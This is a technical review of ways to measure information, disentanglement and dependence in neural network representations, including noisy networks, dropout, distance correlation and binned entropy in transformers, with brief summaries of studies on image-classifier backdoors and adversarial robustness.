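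The score of 0.173 is also hard to interpret. Suppose AlignSAE worked perfectly, so that each slot was positive for questions about its own concept and zero for all others. With six equally common concepts, the yes-or-no label for one concept has an entropy of 0.65 bits. That concept's slot would have all of this information and any other slot only 0.05 bits, so MIG would be 0.93. If the calculation instead divided by the entropy of the full six-way label, which is 2.58 bits, the maximum would be only 0.23. For 20 concepts, the two maximums are 0.99 and 0.07. AlignSAE's scores are therefore either far below the maximum or fairly close to it, depending on what the paper means by the entropy of a concept.

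This example also shows that MIG can work well on sparse units. A slot that is zero for five of the six concepts has the same value for every question about those five, so the perfect slots would get these scores even without bins. A standard sparse autoencoder could benefit in the same way if each of its units were active for only one concept.

Interventions provide better evidence for AlignSAE because they do not require entropy estimates. In the one-step test, amplifying the slot for a different concept made GPT-2 give the corresponding fact about the same person, such as a university instead of a birth date, in 85% of cases at the best layer and strength, although the abstract gives 94.8%. In the two-step test, the intervention worked in only 7.9% of cases, compared with at most 2.7% for the standard autoencoder, even though the correct slot was always the most active at both steps.

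## Networks with noise added to their activations

We can keep the metric and change the network so that I(X;Z) has a finite value that depends on the weights. Goldfeld and colleagues did this by adding independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both during training and afterwards. The researcher chooses the noise's standard deviation, s. Each layer computes its values from the noisy values of the layer before it and then adds its own noise, except the output layer, which adds none.

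Two inputs are now hard to tell apart if their representations are closer together than about s. The mutual information therefore depends on where the weights map the inputs. It also never rises from one layer to the next, whereas a binned estimate can.

### Noisy and ordinary classifiers on MNIST

A noisy network is a useful stand-in for an ordinary one only if the two behave alike. To check this, Goldfeld and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST with different noise levels. The table gives the number of errors on the 10,000 validation images, averaged over eight training runs.

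| Network | Errors |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 |
| s = 0.05 | 50 |
| s = 0.1 | 51 |
| s = 0.2 | 86 |
| s = 0.5 | 2,200 |
| On-off dropout instead of added noise | 39 |

Noise up to 0.1 made almost no difference. The noisy networks also had internal representations similar to the ordinary network's, as measured by cosine similarity. The similarity fell as the noise increased, but it was much higher than the near-zero values expected for unrelated representations. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give a noise level of about 0.01 as suitable for a tanh network, whose activations lie between −1 and 1.

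Despite this similarity, the two networks differ in mutual information, which is finite in the noisy network and constant or infinite in the ordinary one. We can use the noisy network to study how an ordinary network arranges its inputs, but not to measure how much information the ordinary network contains.

### Estimating the entropy of a signal plus known noise

Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate in many dimensions. Goldfeld and colleagues made the problem easier by using the fact that they knew the exact distribution of the noise. Their estimator calculates h(Z) − h(Z|X) for a layer as follows:

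1. Run every input through the network and record the layer's values just before it adds its own noise.
2. Place a Gaussian with standard deviation s on each recorded point. The average of these Gaussians approximates the distribution of Z.
3. Draw random samples from this average and use them to calculate its entropy, which has no simple formula. This gives h(Z).
4. Run a single input through the network many times, with new noise each time, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the recorded values. Averaging the result over inputs gives h(Z|X).
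5. Subtract the second entropy from the first.

Step 4 is unnecessary for the first hidden layer. The only noise there is what is added to that layer's own activations, so h(Z|X) is the entropy of that noise, whatever the weights are. In deeper layers, noise from earlier layers also passes through the weights, so h(Z|X) can change during training.

The estimator's error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples but grows exponentially with the number of units. Even for the small tanh classifier, the theory would have required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 10% of the plotted range. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results. They note that smaller noise requires more samples, so researchers sometimes have to use more noise than is best for the network. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) observed that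 earlier studies had covered only tiny networks or special types of network. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, they extended the analysis to a convolutional network close to realistic size.

### Compression and clustering at different noise levels

Goldfeld and colleagues explained compression with a single tanh unit and four inputs: −3, −1 and 1 in one class, and 3 in the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs are the same and the mutual information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs separate. If the noise is small enough for all four to be distinguished, the mutual information approaches 2 bits. As the weight grows further, the outputs for −3 and −1 converge near the lower limit of tanh, and the mutual information falls to about 1.5 bits. When the output for 1 joins them, it falls to about 0.81 bits, just enough to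 identify the class.

Goldfeld and colleagues observed these two drops with s = 0.01. With much larger noise, the three inputs in the first class were never distinguishable, so the mutual information rose as the two classes separated and never fell. The noise level therefore determined whether the same unit appeared to compress.

Compression and clustering were also linked in a noisy version of the small tanh classifier, with s = 0.005. In its fifth layer, the mutual information rose until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, when inputs of the same class started to cluster. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented tight clusters and removed the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it, so the network did not need compression to generalise. In another run with much larger noise, clusters still formed but the mutual information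 barely fell.

### Noise in the network and noise in the measurement

Saxe and colleagues also used Gaussian noise, but only to calculate the mutual information of an ordinary network. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy object that the result then describes a different system from the one the researcher trained. The ordinary network's later layers still receive exact values and can use differences much smaller than s.

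The difference matters in the earlier example, where we multiplied a ReLU unit's values by 4 and divided its outgoing weights by 4. If noise is added only for the measurement, this rescaling makes the unit appear more informative even though the network's outputs stay the same. If the noise is part of the network, the smaller outgoing weights also divide the noise that reaches the next layer by 4. The next layer then receives a more precise value, and the higher mutual information reflects this.

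Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, added noise only for analysis but made it proportional to the length of the layer's longest representation. Multiplying the whole layer by 4 therefore multiplies the noise by 4, and the mutual information stays the same. Rescaling only one unit can still change the mutual information, because that unit's size relative to the noise can change.

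They also proved that the information about the input beyond the label is at most

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²) nats,

where σ is the noise relative to the longest representation, and V is the average variance within each class after dividing the representations by that same length. If V is 0.0001, the limit is 0.5 nats for σ = 0.01 and 50 nats for σ = 0.001. The arbitrary noise level can change the limit a hundredfold, but V itself does not involve noise. For an ordinary network, we could therefore report V directly as a measure of clustering.

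### Dropout as a source of noise

Few practical networks add Gaussian noise to every unit, but many use dropout during training. Adilova and colleagues proved that on-off dropout leaves I(X;Z) infinite for continuous inputs, while continuous dropout can make it finite.

For on-off dropout, let B be the pattern of units that are on or off in a layer of N units. Learning the pattern can change the mutual information by at most N bits, so

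I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Z|B) − N.

If each of 10 units stays on with probability 0.8, all 10 are on about 11% of the time. That pattern alone makes the average over patterns infinite, and it is still infinite after subtracting 10 bits.

Continuous dropout multiplies each unit's value f_i(X) by a random number D_i from a continuous distribution. In Gaussian dropout, this number has mean 1 and a fixed variance. In information dropout, it has a log-normal distribution, and the network learns how much it should vary for each input. When D_i does not depend on the input and the unit is not exactly zero, the conditional entropy is

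h(Z_i|X) = h(D_i) + E[log2 |f_i(X)|].

The first term is finite, so the only danger is that the second term becomes minus infinity because the unit is too often too close to zero. Adilova and colleagues ruled this out for ReLU networks whose inputs have a bounded density on a bounded region. They treated exact zeros separately, since knowing which units are zero provides only finite information. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

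Multiplicative noise avoids the problem of scale, because a unit that is four times larger also has four times as much noise, but adding a constant to a unit's values causes a similar problem. Suppose a unit's values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and Gaussian dropout has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise is then about as large as the variation in the unit, which leaves about 0.5 bits of mutual information. Adding 90 to every value makes the noise ten times larger and leaves less than 0.01 bits. The next layer's biases could cancel this offset, so the two versions of the network would produce the same outputs without dropout.

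#### Experiments with continuous dropout

In their 2023 experiments, Adilova and colleagues applied Gaussian dropout to two MNIST classifiers and to a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Their estimator showed clear compression in all three networks. Binning showed none, possibly because binned estimates quickly reach their maximum in wide layers. In one experiment with information dropout, however, a smaller network gained information throughout training.

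These results apply only while dropout is switched on, which it normally is not after training.

The 2026 study compared about 500 trained models, including small transformers, to see whether low mutual information goes with tight clusters. Half of the experiments used Gaussian dropout, and the others used encoders that learn how much Gaussian noise to add for each input, as a VAE does. In both groups, models with tighter clusters tended to have more information about the input. On the training data, the rank correlation between information and the looseness of the clusters was −0.75 for learned noise and −0.46 for dropout. In some dropout experiments the correlation was positive.

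The apparent conflict with the earlier finding that clustering causes compression comes from how the experiments handled noise. Goldfeld and colleagues kept the noise fixed and followed each network through training, so tighter clusters made inputs harder to distinguish. An encoder that learns its own noise can also lose information by adding more noise, which spreads the clusters out. Adilova and colleagues illustrated this with a toy model in which strong noise and tight clusters both produced low mutual information. We therefore cannot tell from a low value alone which of the two occurred.

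### Image classifiers with backdoors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, used noisy networks to study backdoor attacks. In these attacks, someone adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images so that the classifier learns to assign any image with the trigger to a chosen class. Liu and colleagues wanted to compare how much information the network keeps about clean and altered images. Without noise, the mutual information would be the same for any two sets of the same size, as long as the network kept all their images distinct.

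They added noise with s = 0.4 after the activations in ResNet-18 and VGG16, another convolutional network. To keep ResNet-18's accuracy above 90%, they also had to use a smaller filter in the first layer and remove an early pooling step. In ResNet-18, images with a visible patch kept more information than clean images, while those with a faint pattern blended over the whole picture ended training with almost none.

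Halving the noise to 0.2 raised all the values but preserved these patterns. This makes the comparison between attacks more credible, although two noise levels are a limited test. The absolute values depend on the noise, and the findings are about the modified classifiers, not the standard versions.

### A variational encoder on a frozen layer

Stricker, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2024), in *Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning*, kept the network deterministic and put the noise in a separate encoder. They trained small networks to recognise the digits 1, 2 and 6, using ordinary backpropagation, backpropagation with weight constraints, or their own learning rule. They then froze the hidden layer H and trained a variational encoder to turn its values into a random vector Z.

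The reported I(X;Z) measures the information about the input X in the added encoder's output Z, although it was presented as a measure of how much the hidden layer H compresses X. Since the encoder receives only H, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;H), but it can be much lower if the encoder adds a lot of noise. I(X;H) is still constant or infinite if the layer keeps all the images distinct.

| Units in H | Units in Z | Backpropagation, bits | New learning rule, bits |
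|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 22.50 | 12.80 |
| 30 | 15 | 127.62 | 52.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 435.93 | 198.33 |
| 200 | 100 | 518.79 | 372.66 |

Most of these values are too high to be the mutual information with a stored image. MNIST contains 70,000 images, so identifying one takes at most 16.1 bits. Stricker and colleagues probably calculated the average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for each image and a fixed reference distribution instead. This average equals I(X;Z) plus the KL divergence between the overall distribution of Z and the reference, so it is an upper bound on I(X;Z).

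A standard variational encoder includes a penalty that keeps this divergence small. Stricker and colleagues set the penalty to zero so that the encoder would not compress the representation further, but this also allowed the bound to become very loose. Treating the images as samples from an unlimited population removes the 16.1-bit maximum, but the bound is just as loose. The lower scores for the new learning rule therefore do not show that its hidden layers contain less information. The score also grows with the size of the encoder, which had half as many units as the hidden layer.

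### Disentanglement scores with added noise

Adding noise makes the conditional entropy h(z_i|x) finite, but it is still not a good measure of a unit's disentanglement. If every unit has the same noise and receives noiseless inputs, h(z_i|x) is the same for all of them. In deeper layers it can differ between units, but the differences reflect how strongly the weights amplify noise from earlier layers, not which factor each unit represents.

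The mutual information I(X;z_i) differs between units, but the noise level can change their ranking. Suppose one unit outputs 0 or 1 to represent a binary factor, such as whether a shape is filled in. A second unit represents 32 horizontal positions with the values 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.31. All values of each factor are equally likely. The last column shows the position unit with its values multiplied by 10.

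| Noise s | h(z_i\|x), any unit | I(X;z_i), binary unit | I(X;z_i), position unit | I(X;z_i), position unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −7.92 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 1.00 | 3.03 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.27 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 3.03 |

The position unit is more informative with s = 0.01, but the binary unit is more informative with s = 0.1. Scaling up the position unit reverses the ranking again. If the network was trained with this noise, the ranking at s = 0.1 reflects a real limit, because later layers could not recover the position precisely from the original, smaller values. If we added the noise only for the measurement, later layers could recover the position perfectly at either scale, and the ranking would reflect only our choice of s and the unit's scale.

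Adding noise can fix one serious failure of WSEPIN. Without noise, the almost clean units a + 0.01b and b + 0.01a in the 1,024 heart images score zero, the same as thoroughly mixed units. With s = 0.1, each unit still identifies its main position but has only 0.44 bits of information about the other position. Their WSEPIN rises to 4.56 bits, which is sensibly between 5 for perfectly clean units and about 2.7 for a + 1.414b and b + 1.414a. But the score for the same almost clean units falls to 1.97 bits with s = 0.01 and to zero with s = 0.001.

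*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* describes added noise as one of several modelling choices that can produce finite information values. A researcher could make the noise less arbitrary by training the network with it, keeping the noise level s small enough to preserve accuracy, and reporting disentanglement scores at several noise levels. This requires training a new network, so it cannot make the scores of an existing deterministic network valid.

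## Distance correlation and reconstruction error in four causal image classifiers

Scoring a deterministic network without retraining it requires metrics that work on its unmodified activations. Ness and colleagues argued that the existing entropy-based metrics were unsuitable for this, then tried two alternatives on image classifiers.

### The claim and its source

Ness and colleagues called entropy-based metrics "provably vacuous" for deterministic networks, including standard convolutional networks and transformers. They gave the metrics of Do and Tran and of Duan and colleagues as examples, and cited Goldfeld and colleagues in support.

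Goldfeld and colleagues had used those words only about I(X;Z) for a whole layer, in networks with strictly increasing activation functions. They did not discuss disentanglement metrics or transformers. Three of the four classifiers in the new study used the standard ResNet-18, whose ReLU activations are not strictly increasing, so the result does not cover them.

Part of the broader claim is still correct. Do and Tran's WSEPIN fails without encoder noise, and Nikolaou and colleagues supplied the missing proof for transformers with smooth activation functions two years later.

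The claim that entropy-based metrics are "provably vacuous" is accurate for H(Z|X), and for I(X;Z) in networks that map distinct inputs to distinct representations, but not for every metric it was meant to cover. Mutual information between two units, or between a unit and a label as in MIG, can be finite and depend on the weights. Duan and colleagues' score uses the encoder's noise only to decide which units to include.

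### Distance correlation on three images

Ness and colleagues took their replacement metrics from *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (Liu, Thermos and colleagues, 2020). That study examined models that split an image into content, such as the layout of objects, and style, such as colour. The models represented content as a stack of two-dimensional maps and style as a short vector, so metrics designed for the units of a single vector did not apply.

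One replacement is distance correlation. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced it as a general measure of dependence. Roughly, it is high when images that are far apart in one signal also tend to be far apart in the other.

Suppose a network has two signals, C and S, and we record them for three images. C takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and S takes the values 1, 0 and 1. S is the square of C, so the two are clearly dependent, but their ordinary correlation is zero. We calculate the distance correlation as follows:

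1. Measure the distance between every pair of images, separately for each signal.
2. Centre the distances. From each one, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column in the table of distances, then add the overall average. For C, the row averages are 1, 2/3 and 1, and the overall average is 8/9. The distance of 2 between images 1 and 3 becomes 2 − 1 − 1 + 8/9 = 8/9.
3. Multiply the centred distances of the two signals, pair by pair, and average the products.
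4. Do the same for each signal with itself, and use the results to scale the answer to between 0 and 1.

| Images | Distance in C | Distance in S | Centred C | Centred S | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | −4/9 | −8/9 | 32/81 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
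| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 8/9 | −2/9 | −16/81 |

Each pair of different images counts twice, once in each order, so there are nine products. They add up to 72/81 and their average is 0.099. The same average is 0.494 for C with itself and 0.198 for S with itself. The distance correlation is therefore

√(0.099 / √(0.494 × 0.198)) = 0.56.

Székely and colleagues proved that if two signals have finite average magnitudes, their distance correlation over the full distribution of inputs, rather than a sample, is zero only when the signals are independent.

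Unlike WSEPIN, distance correlation can distinguish slight from thorough mixing without added noise or bins. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (Edelmann, Fokianos and Pitsillou, 2017) gives a formula for the distance correlation between two normal variables whose ordinary correlation is known. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, the distance correlation is about 0.02 between the slightly mixed units a + 0.01b and b + 0.01a, and about 0.92 between the thoroughly mixed units a + 1.414b and b + 1.414a.

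Edelmann and colleagues also note that distance correlation stays the same if we shift, rotate or uniformly rescale either signal. This solves the problem of scale for a signal as a whole, though rescaling only one of its units can still change the value. Because rotation has no effect, distance correlation measures how well two groups of units are separated, but cannot show whether each unit within a group represents a single factor.

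### Information over Bias

Distance correlation can also be zero because one signal contains everything and the other contains only noise. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second metric, Information over Bias (IoB), to check whether each signal is informative about the image. They train one decoder to rebuild images from the representation z, and another to rebuild them from a constant input that is the same for every image. The second decoder can learn only what the images have in common. For each test image they calculate

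(squared error of the decoder given a constant) / (squared error of the decoder given z),

and IoB is the average of this ratio over the images. If the errors are 0.08 and 0.02 for every image, IoB is 4. A value of 1 should mean that z contains nothing about the particular image. Ness and colleagues report 1 − 1/IoB, which is 0.75 in this example, and call it pixel-level information.

Neither metric requires a random encoder or labelled factors, because both use only the activations that each image produces. The two signals can differ in size, because distance correlation compares only distances within each signal and a decoder can have different numbers of inputs and outputs.

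Liu and colleagues justify IoB by linking low reconstruction error to high mutual information. But mutual information is already at its maximum for any deterministic network that keeps all images distinct. An unlimited decoder could rebuild every image perfectly from the activations of any such network, so IoB would also fail to distinguish between these networks. IoB is useful because real decoders are limited and cannot easily recover very fine variations in the activations. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' advice to design decoders that reconstruct the images as well as possible.

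### The four classifiers

Ness and colleagues studied classifiers designed to separate a causal signal C from a confounder signal S. C should represent the subject of the image, such as a cat, and S should represent everything else, such as the background and lighting, which may correlate with the class without determining it. Many researchers suspect that adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make a classifier fail, exploit such correlations. If so, better separation should make a classifier more robust to these attacks.

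The four models obtain their signals in different ways:

- **CAMA** is a VAE. Its confounder signal is a random sample from an encoder, and its causal signal is a hidden state that represents the class label.
- **CausalAdv** applies two linear projections to the features of a ResNet-18, with a constraint that keeps the two resulting vectors perpendicular.
- **DICE** blanks out the pixels that matter most to a reference classifier. The confounder signal comes from the blanked image, and the causal signal comes from the full image plus an average of stored confounder images.
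- **CaaM** multiplies features by a mask with values between 0 and 1 to get the causal signal, and by one minus the mask to get the confounder signal.

They trained each model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10. They defined separation as one minus the distance correlation between C and S. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Separation | Pixel information in C | Pixel information in S | Trained on attacked images |
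|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 0.917 | 0.156 | 0.368 | No |
| CausalAdv | 0.819 | 0.190 | 0.006 | Yes |
| DICE | 0.424 | 0.455 | 0.275 | Yes |
| CaaM | 0.132 | 0.415 | 0.460 | No |

The separation scores differ widely between models, so distance correlation avoids the constant values that make I(X;Z) useless. DICE scored 0.743 on MNIST but 0.196 on CIFAR-100, although Ness and colleagues describe separation as largely independent of the dataset.

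They then attacked the models in seven standard settings. The next table gives each model's accuracy on clean images and its average accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 95.6 → 81.8 | 35.1 → 23.3 | 15.2 → 9.2 |
| CausalAdv | 99.3 → 97.4 | 80.5 → 45.4 | 52.4 → 23.7 |
| DICE | 99.1 → 97.0 | 79.3 → 39.7 | 52.1 → 22.3 |
| CaaM | 99.6 → 18.3 | 83.6 → 4.5 | 54.7 → 1.7 |

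Models with greater separation lost fewer percentage points of accuracy under attack (r = 0.820, p = 0.001). Models with more pixel information in the confounder signal were less robust, as measured by the share of accuracy lost (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). Ness and colleagues called the separation result strong evidence that causal disentanglement helps robustness, but warned that four models and three simple datasets do not allow definite conclusions.

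### How strong the correlation is

The correlations are computed from twelve model-dataset pairs, which are not independent because each model appears three times. Averaging over the datasets leaves four points, one per model. Their correlation is stronger, at 0.89, but with so few points its p-value is about 0.11.

CaaM strongly affects the correlation between separation and robustness, which falls from 0.82 to 0.48 without its three points, with a p-value of about 0.19. It had the lowest separation on two of the three datasets and by far the largest losses on all three. CaaM was designed to recognise objects in unusual contexts, not to resist attacks, so its losses may have little to do with its separation score.

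The correlation between separation and robustness also depends on how we measure robustness. On CIFAR-100, CAMA lost only 6 percentage points of accuracy under attack, but its accuracy was only 15.2% to begin with. CausalAdv lost 28.7 points and was still more than twice as accurate as CAMA under attack. Separation does not correlate significantly with accuracy under attack (r = 0.429). It does correlate significantly with the share of accuracy lost (r = 0.720, p = 0.008), but removing CaaM reduces r to about 0.36.

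Ness and colleagues tested 20 correlations, pairing each of five measurements with each of four measures of performance. At a threshold of 0.05, we would expect about one of the 20 to be significant by chance. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. The correlation of 0.820 meets this stricter threshold if we treat the twelve points as independent, but the correlation for pixel information does not.

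CausalAdv and DICE, the two models trained on attacked images, had the highest accuracy under attack on every dataset. On average, they also had less pixel information in their confounder signals than the two models trained without attacked images. The study therefore does not show whether removing this information makes a classifier robust, or whether training on attacked images both removes the information and makes the classifier robust.

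Comparing CausalAdv with DICE is fairer, since both were trained on attacked images and used a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv had a separation of 0.896 against 0.196 for DICE, but its accuracy under attack was only 1.4 percentage points higher. On CIFAR-10, the separations were 0.845 and 0.332, and CausalAdv's accuracy under attack was 5.7 points higher. These accuracy differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and the models differ in other ways. Late in DICE's training on CIFAR-100, separation began to rise while accuracy under one of the attacks fell. Ness and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason.

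### Sample size and dimension

Estimates of distance correlation from a finite sample are usually positive even when the signals are independent, and this bias grows as each signal contains more numbers. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, drew 30 samples of two independent signals. The estimate was 0.43 when each signal was a single number, 0.97 with 64 numbers and 0.996 with 512.

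More samples reduce this bias but do not necessarily make it negligible. For n images and two independent signals, each with p independent units of equal variance, their formulas imply an estimate of about

√(4p / (n + 4p))

when p is large. With 10,000 images, the size of the test sets that Ness and colleagues used, this gives 0.14 for 50 units and 0.41 for 512. Units in trained networks are usually correlated, which lowers the bias. It must have been much smaller than 0.41 for CausalAdv on CIFAR-100, where the estimate was only 0.10. But the bias can differ between models, so small differences in separation are unreliable. It cannot explain CaaM's estimate of 0.98 on MNIST, which would require signals with tens of thousands of independent units.

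Székely and Rizzo also proposed a corrected estimate, which stayed close to zero at every dimension in their example. It estimates the squared distance correlation and can be slightly negative. Monroy-Castillo, Jácome and Cao (2024) found in *Improved distance correlation estimation* that when signals are independent or nearly so, the estimate is often negative and therefore has no real square root. We can avoid this problem by reporting the squared value, as the language-model study *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does. The study by Ness and colleagues gives the uncorrected formula.

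Even the exact distance correlation can be misleading when the signals differ greatly in size. Suppose C is one standard normal unit, and S has 512 units, consisting of an exact copy of C and 511 independent units with the same distribution. The copy barely affects the distances in S, so the distance correlation is about 0.20. The separation score would be 0.80, close to CausalAdv's average, although S contains everything in C. Distance correlation can be computed for signals of different sizes, but that doesn't make scores comparable across models whose signal sizes differ.

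### Decoders and pixels

Liu and colleagues tested both metrics on synthetic images of a teapot with known pose and colour. They used an outline of the teapot as the content signal and its three colour values as the style signal, then replaced these with random numbers.

| Content and style signals | Distance correlation | IoB of content | IoB of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| True content, true style | 0.17 | 1.73 | 2.47 |
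| Random content, random style | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| True content, style mixed with pose | 0.53 | 1.73 | 2.70 |

Distance correlation correctly identified the mixed signals in the last row. But random content had an IoB of 1.41, when it should have scored 1 because it contained no information about the images. On the scale that Ness and colleagues use, this is 0.29, higher than the average pixel information in the causal signals of CAMA and CausalAdv. The images and decoders were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that an uninformative signal can get a moderate score.

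Averaging the ratios may be part of the problem. Suppose two decoders ignore their inputs, and each always produces the same picture, slightly different from the other's. On two test images, the errors are 0.02 and 0.04 for the decoder given a constant, and 0.04 and 0.02 for the decoder given z. The decoders are equally good on average, but the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so IoB is 1.25. Dividing the average errors instead would give 1. Liu and colleagues point out that randomness in training can push IoB slightly below 1, and they average several runs to reduce this effect.

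The design of the decoder affects the comparison between signals too. Liu and colleagues used convolutional decoders for content, while most of their style decoders started with fully connected layers, and the number of layers varied between applications. If one decoder is better suited to its signal, that signal will seem more informative.

IoB also gives the most weight to whatever changes the most pixels. In a model for heart scans, the style signal had an IoB of 1.00, which should mean it was uninformative, but its distance correlation with the images was 0.43. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scans all had similar styles, so a decoder could reconstruct them well using an average style. For a classifier, a small detail that determines the class may matter far more than a large patch of sky but contribute much less to IoB.

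### Independent signals that mean little

In the teapot test, the two random signals had a lower distance correlation than the true content and style, so they would get a better separation score. Liu and colleagues anticipated this problem, which is why they use distance correlation together with measures of informativeness.

CausalAdv had a separation of 0.819, but its confounder signal had almost no pixel information (0.006) and a distance correlation of only 0.128 with the image. Random content in the teapot test scored higher, at 0.16, although its true distance correlation with the images was zero. CausalAdv may therefore have achieved its high separation by leaving the confounder signal nearly empty rather than by storing the background there. Ness and colleagues argue that an informative confounder signal may not be desirable in a causal classifier. That is reasonable if the only goal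 is robustness, but a nearly empty signal is poor evidence that the network has disentangled the subject from the background.

CAMA, the only model with a random encoder, has the highest separation, but some of its advantage may come from noise. Its confounder signal is a random sample, and adding independent noise to a signal usually lowers its distance correlation with everything else. If CAMA's causal signal depends only on the class label, as its description suggests, the score measures whether the confounder signal is independent of the class. DICE's causal signal comes from an image that still includes the background, which makes a high separation harder to achieve.

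CaaM's low score may come from its mask. If the mask is close to one half everywhere, both signals are roughly the same features multiplied by one half, so their distance correlation is close to 1.

Two signals can be informative and independent without matching the subject and the background. In the earlier Gaussian example, the rotated units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 have a distance correlation of zero, although each mixes both factors equally. We would need images with labelled backgrounds, or images in which we can change the background without changing the subject, to test whether a signal represents the background.

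## Binned activations and linguistic labels in transformers

Labels are easier to obtain for text than for the backgrounds of photographs, because we know every word in a sentence. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, use such labels to apply entropy to deterministic transformers. They condition on a label, such as a token's identity or part of speech, rather than on the whole input, as in H(Z|X).

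The conditional entropy H(Z|label) is not automatically zero in a deterministic transformer, because the label does not determine the representation. A transformer computes each token's vector from the surrounding sentence, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about money and another in a sentence about a river. The full sentence determines each token's vector, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the same token appearing in many different sentences.

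Conditioning on the token does not solve the problem by itself. If a token occurs m times and gets a different vector each time, the exact H(Z|token) is log2 m, whatever the weights are, so Conklin and Smith also bin the activations.

### Four measures from one set of bins

The method has four steps:

1. Run every sentence through the network and record the vector for each token.
2. For each unit, divide the range between its lowest and highest recorded values into N bins of equal width.
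3. Calculate the entropy of each unit's bin numbers, with a standard correction for small samples, and average over the units. This gives H(Z).
4. Do the same for only those vectors that share a label. This gives H(Z|label).

For a set S of labels, such as all tokens, the four measures are

information = H(Z)
variation = (1/|S|) Σ H(Z|label)
regularity = (1/|S|) Σ [H(Z) − H(Z|label)]
disentanglement = (1/|S|) Σ JSD(P(Z|label), P(Z|other labels)).

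Conklin and Smith divide the first three by log2 N, so that 1 means an even spread over all bins. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how little two distributions P and Q overlap. If M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no bins in common.

Suppose a network has one unit, and the tokens "bank" and "shop" each occur in four sentences. The unit's eight values are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Four bins of width 0.25 contain two values each, so the information is 2 bits. The table shows three ways of dividing these values between the tokens, with the measures in bits.

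| Values for "bank" | Values for "shop" | Variation | Regularity | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, "bank" falls into the first bin twice and into the second and third bins once each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The counts for "shop" are reversed, so its entropy is also 1.5 bits. Regularity is therefore 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits. Disentanglement is also 0.5 bits here, but only because there are two equally common tokens.

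With 11 bins, every value has its own bin, and all three rows have a variation of 2 bits, a regularity of 1 bit and a disentanglement of 1 bit. The labels make the conditional entropy greater than zero, but the differences between networks come from the bins. As with the mutual information gap, this is less of a problem when each bin contains many occurrences of each token.

### Two phases of training on SLOG and CFQ

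Conklin and Smith trained transformers with a two-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder on two tasks. In SLOG, the model translates sentences into logical expressions. In CFQ, it translates questions about films into database queries. Both datasets include a difficult test set that combines familiar elements in new ways. The models had 64, 128 or 256 units per vector. Conklin and Smith took their measurements from the encoder.

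The table gives the final scores of the medium model, averaged over ten training runs. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens.

| Dataset and label | Variation | Regularity | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOG, part of speech | 0.920 | 0.036 | 0.148 |
| SLOG, token | 0.850 | 0.107 | 0.353 |
| SLOG, bigram | 0.754 | 0.097 | 0.373 |
| CFQ, part of speech | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| CFQ, token | 0.900 | 0.053 | 0.196 |
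| CFQ, bigram | 0.837 | 0.063 | 0.241 |

Information was 0.957 on SLOG and 0.953 on CFQ, so the average unit's values were spread almost evenly over its bins. Knowing the token reduced this spread only slightly.

By the formulas, variation and regularity should add up to information. They do for tokens and parts of speech, but for SLOG bigrams they add up to 0.851, which is almost exactly the variation for tokens. Bigram regularity therefore seems to measure context, specifically what the neighbouring token adds when we already know the token itself.

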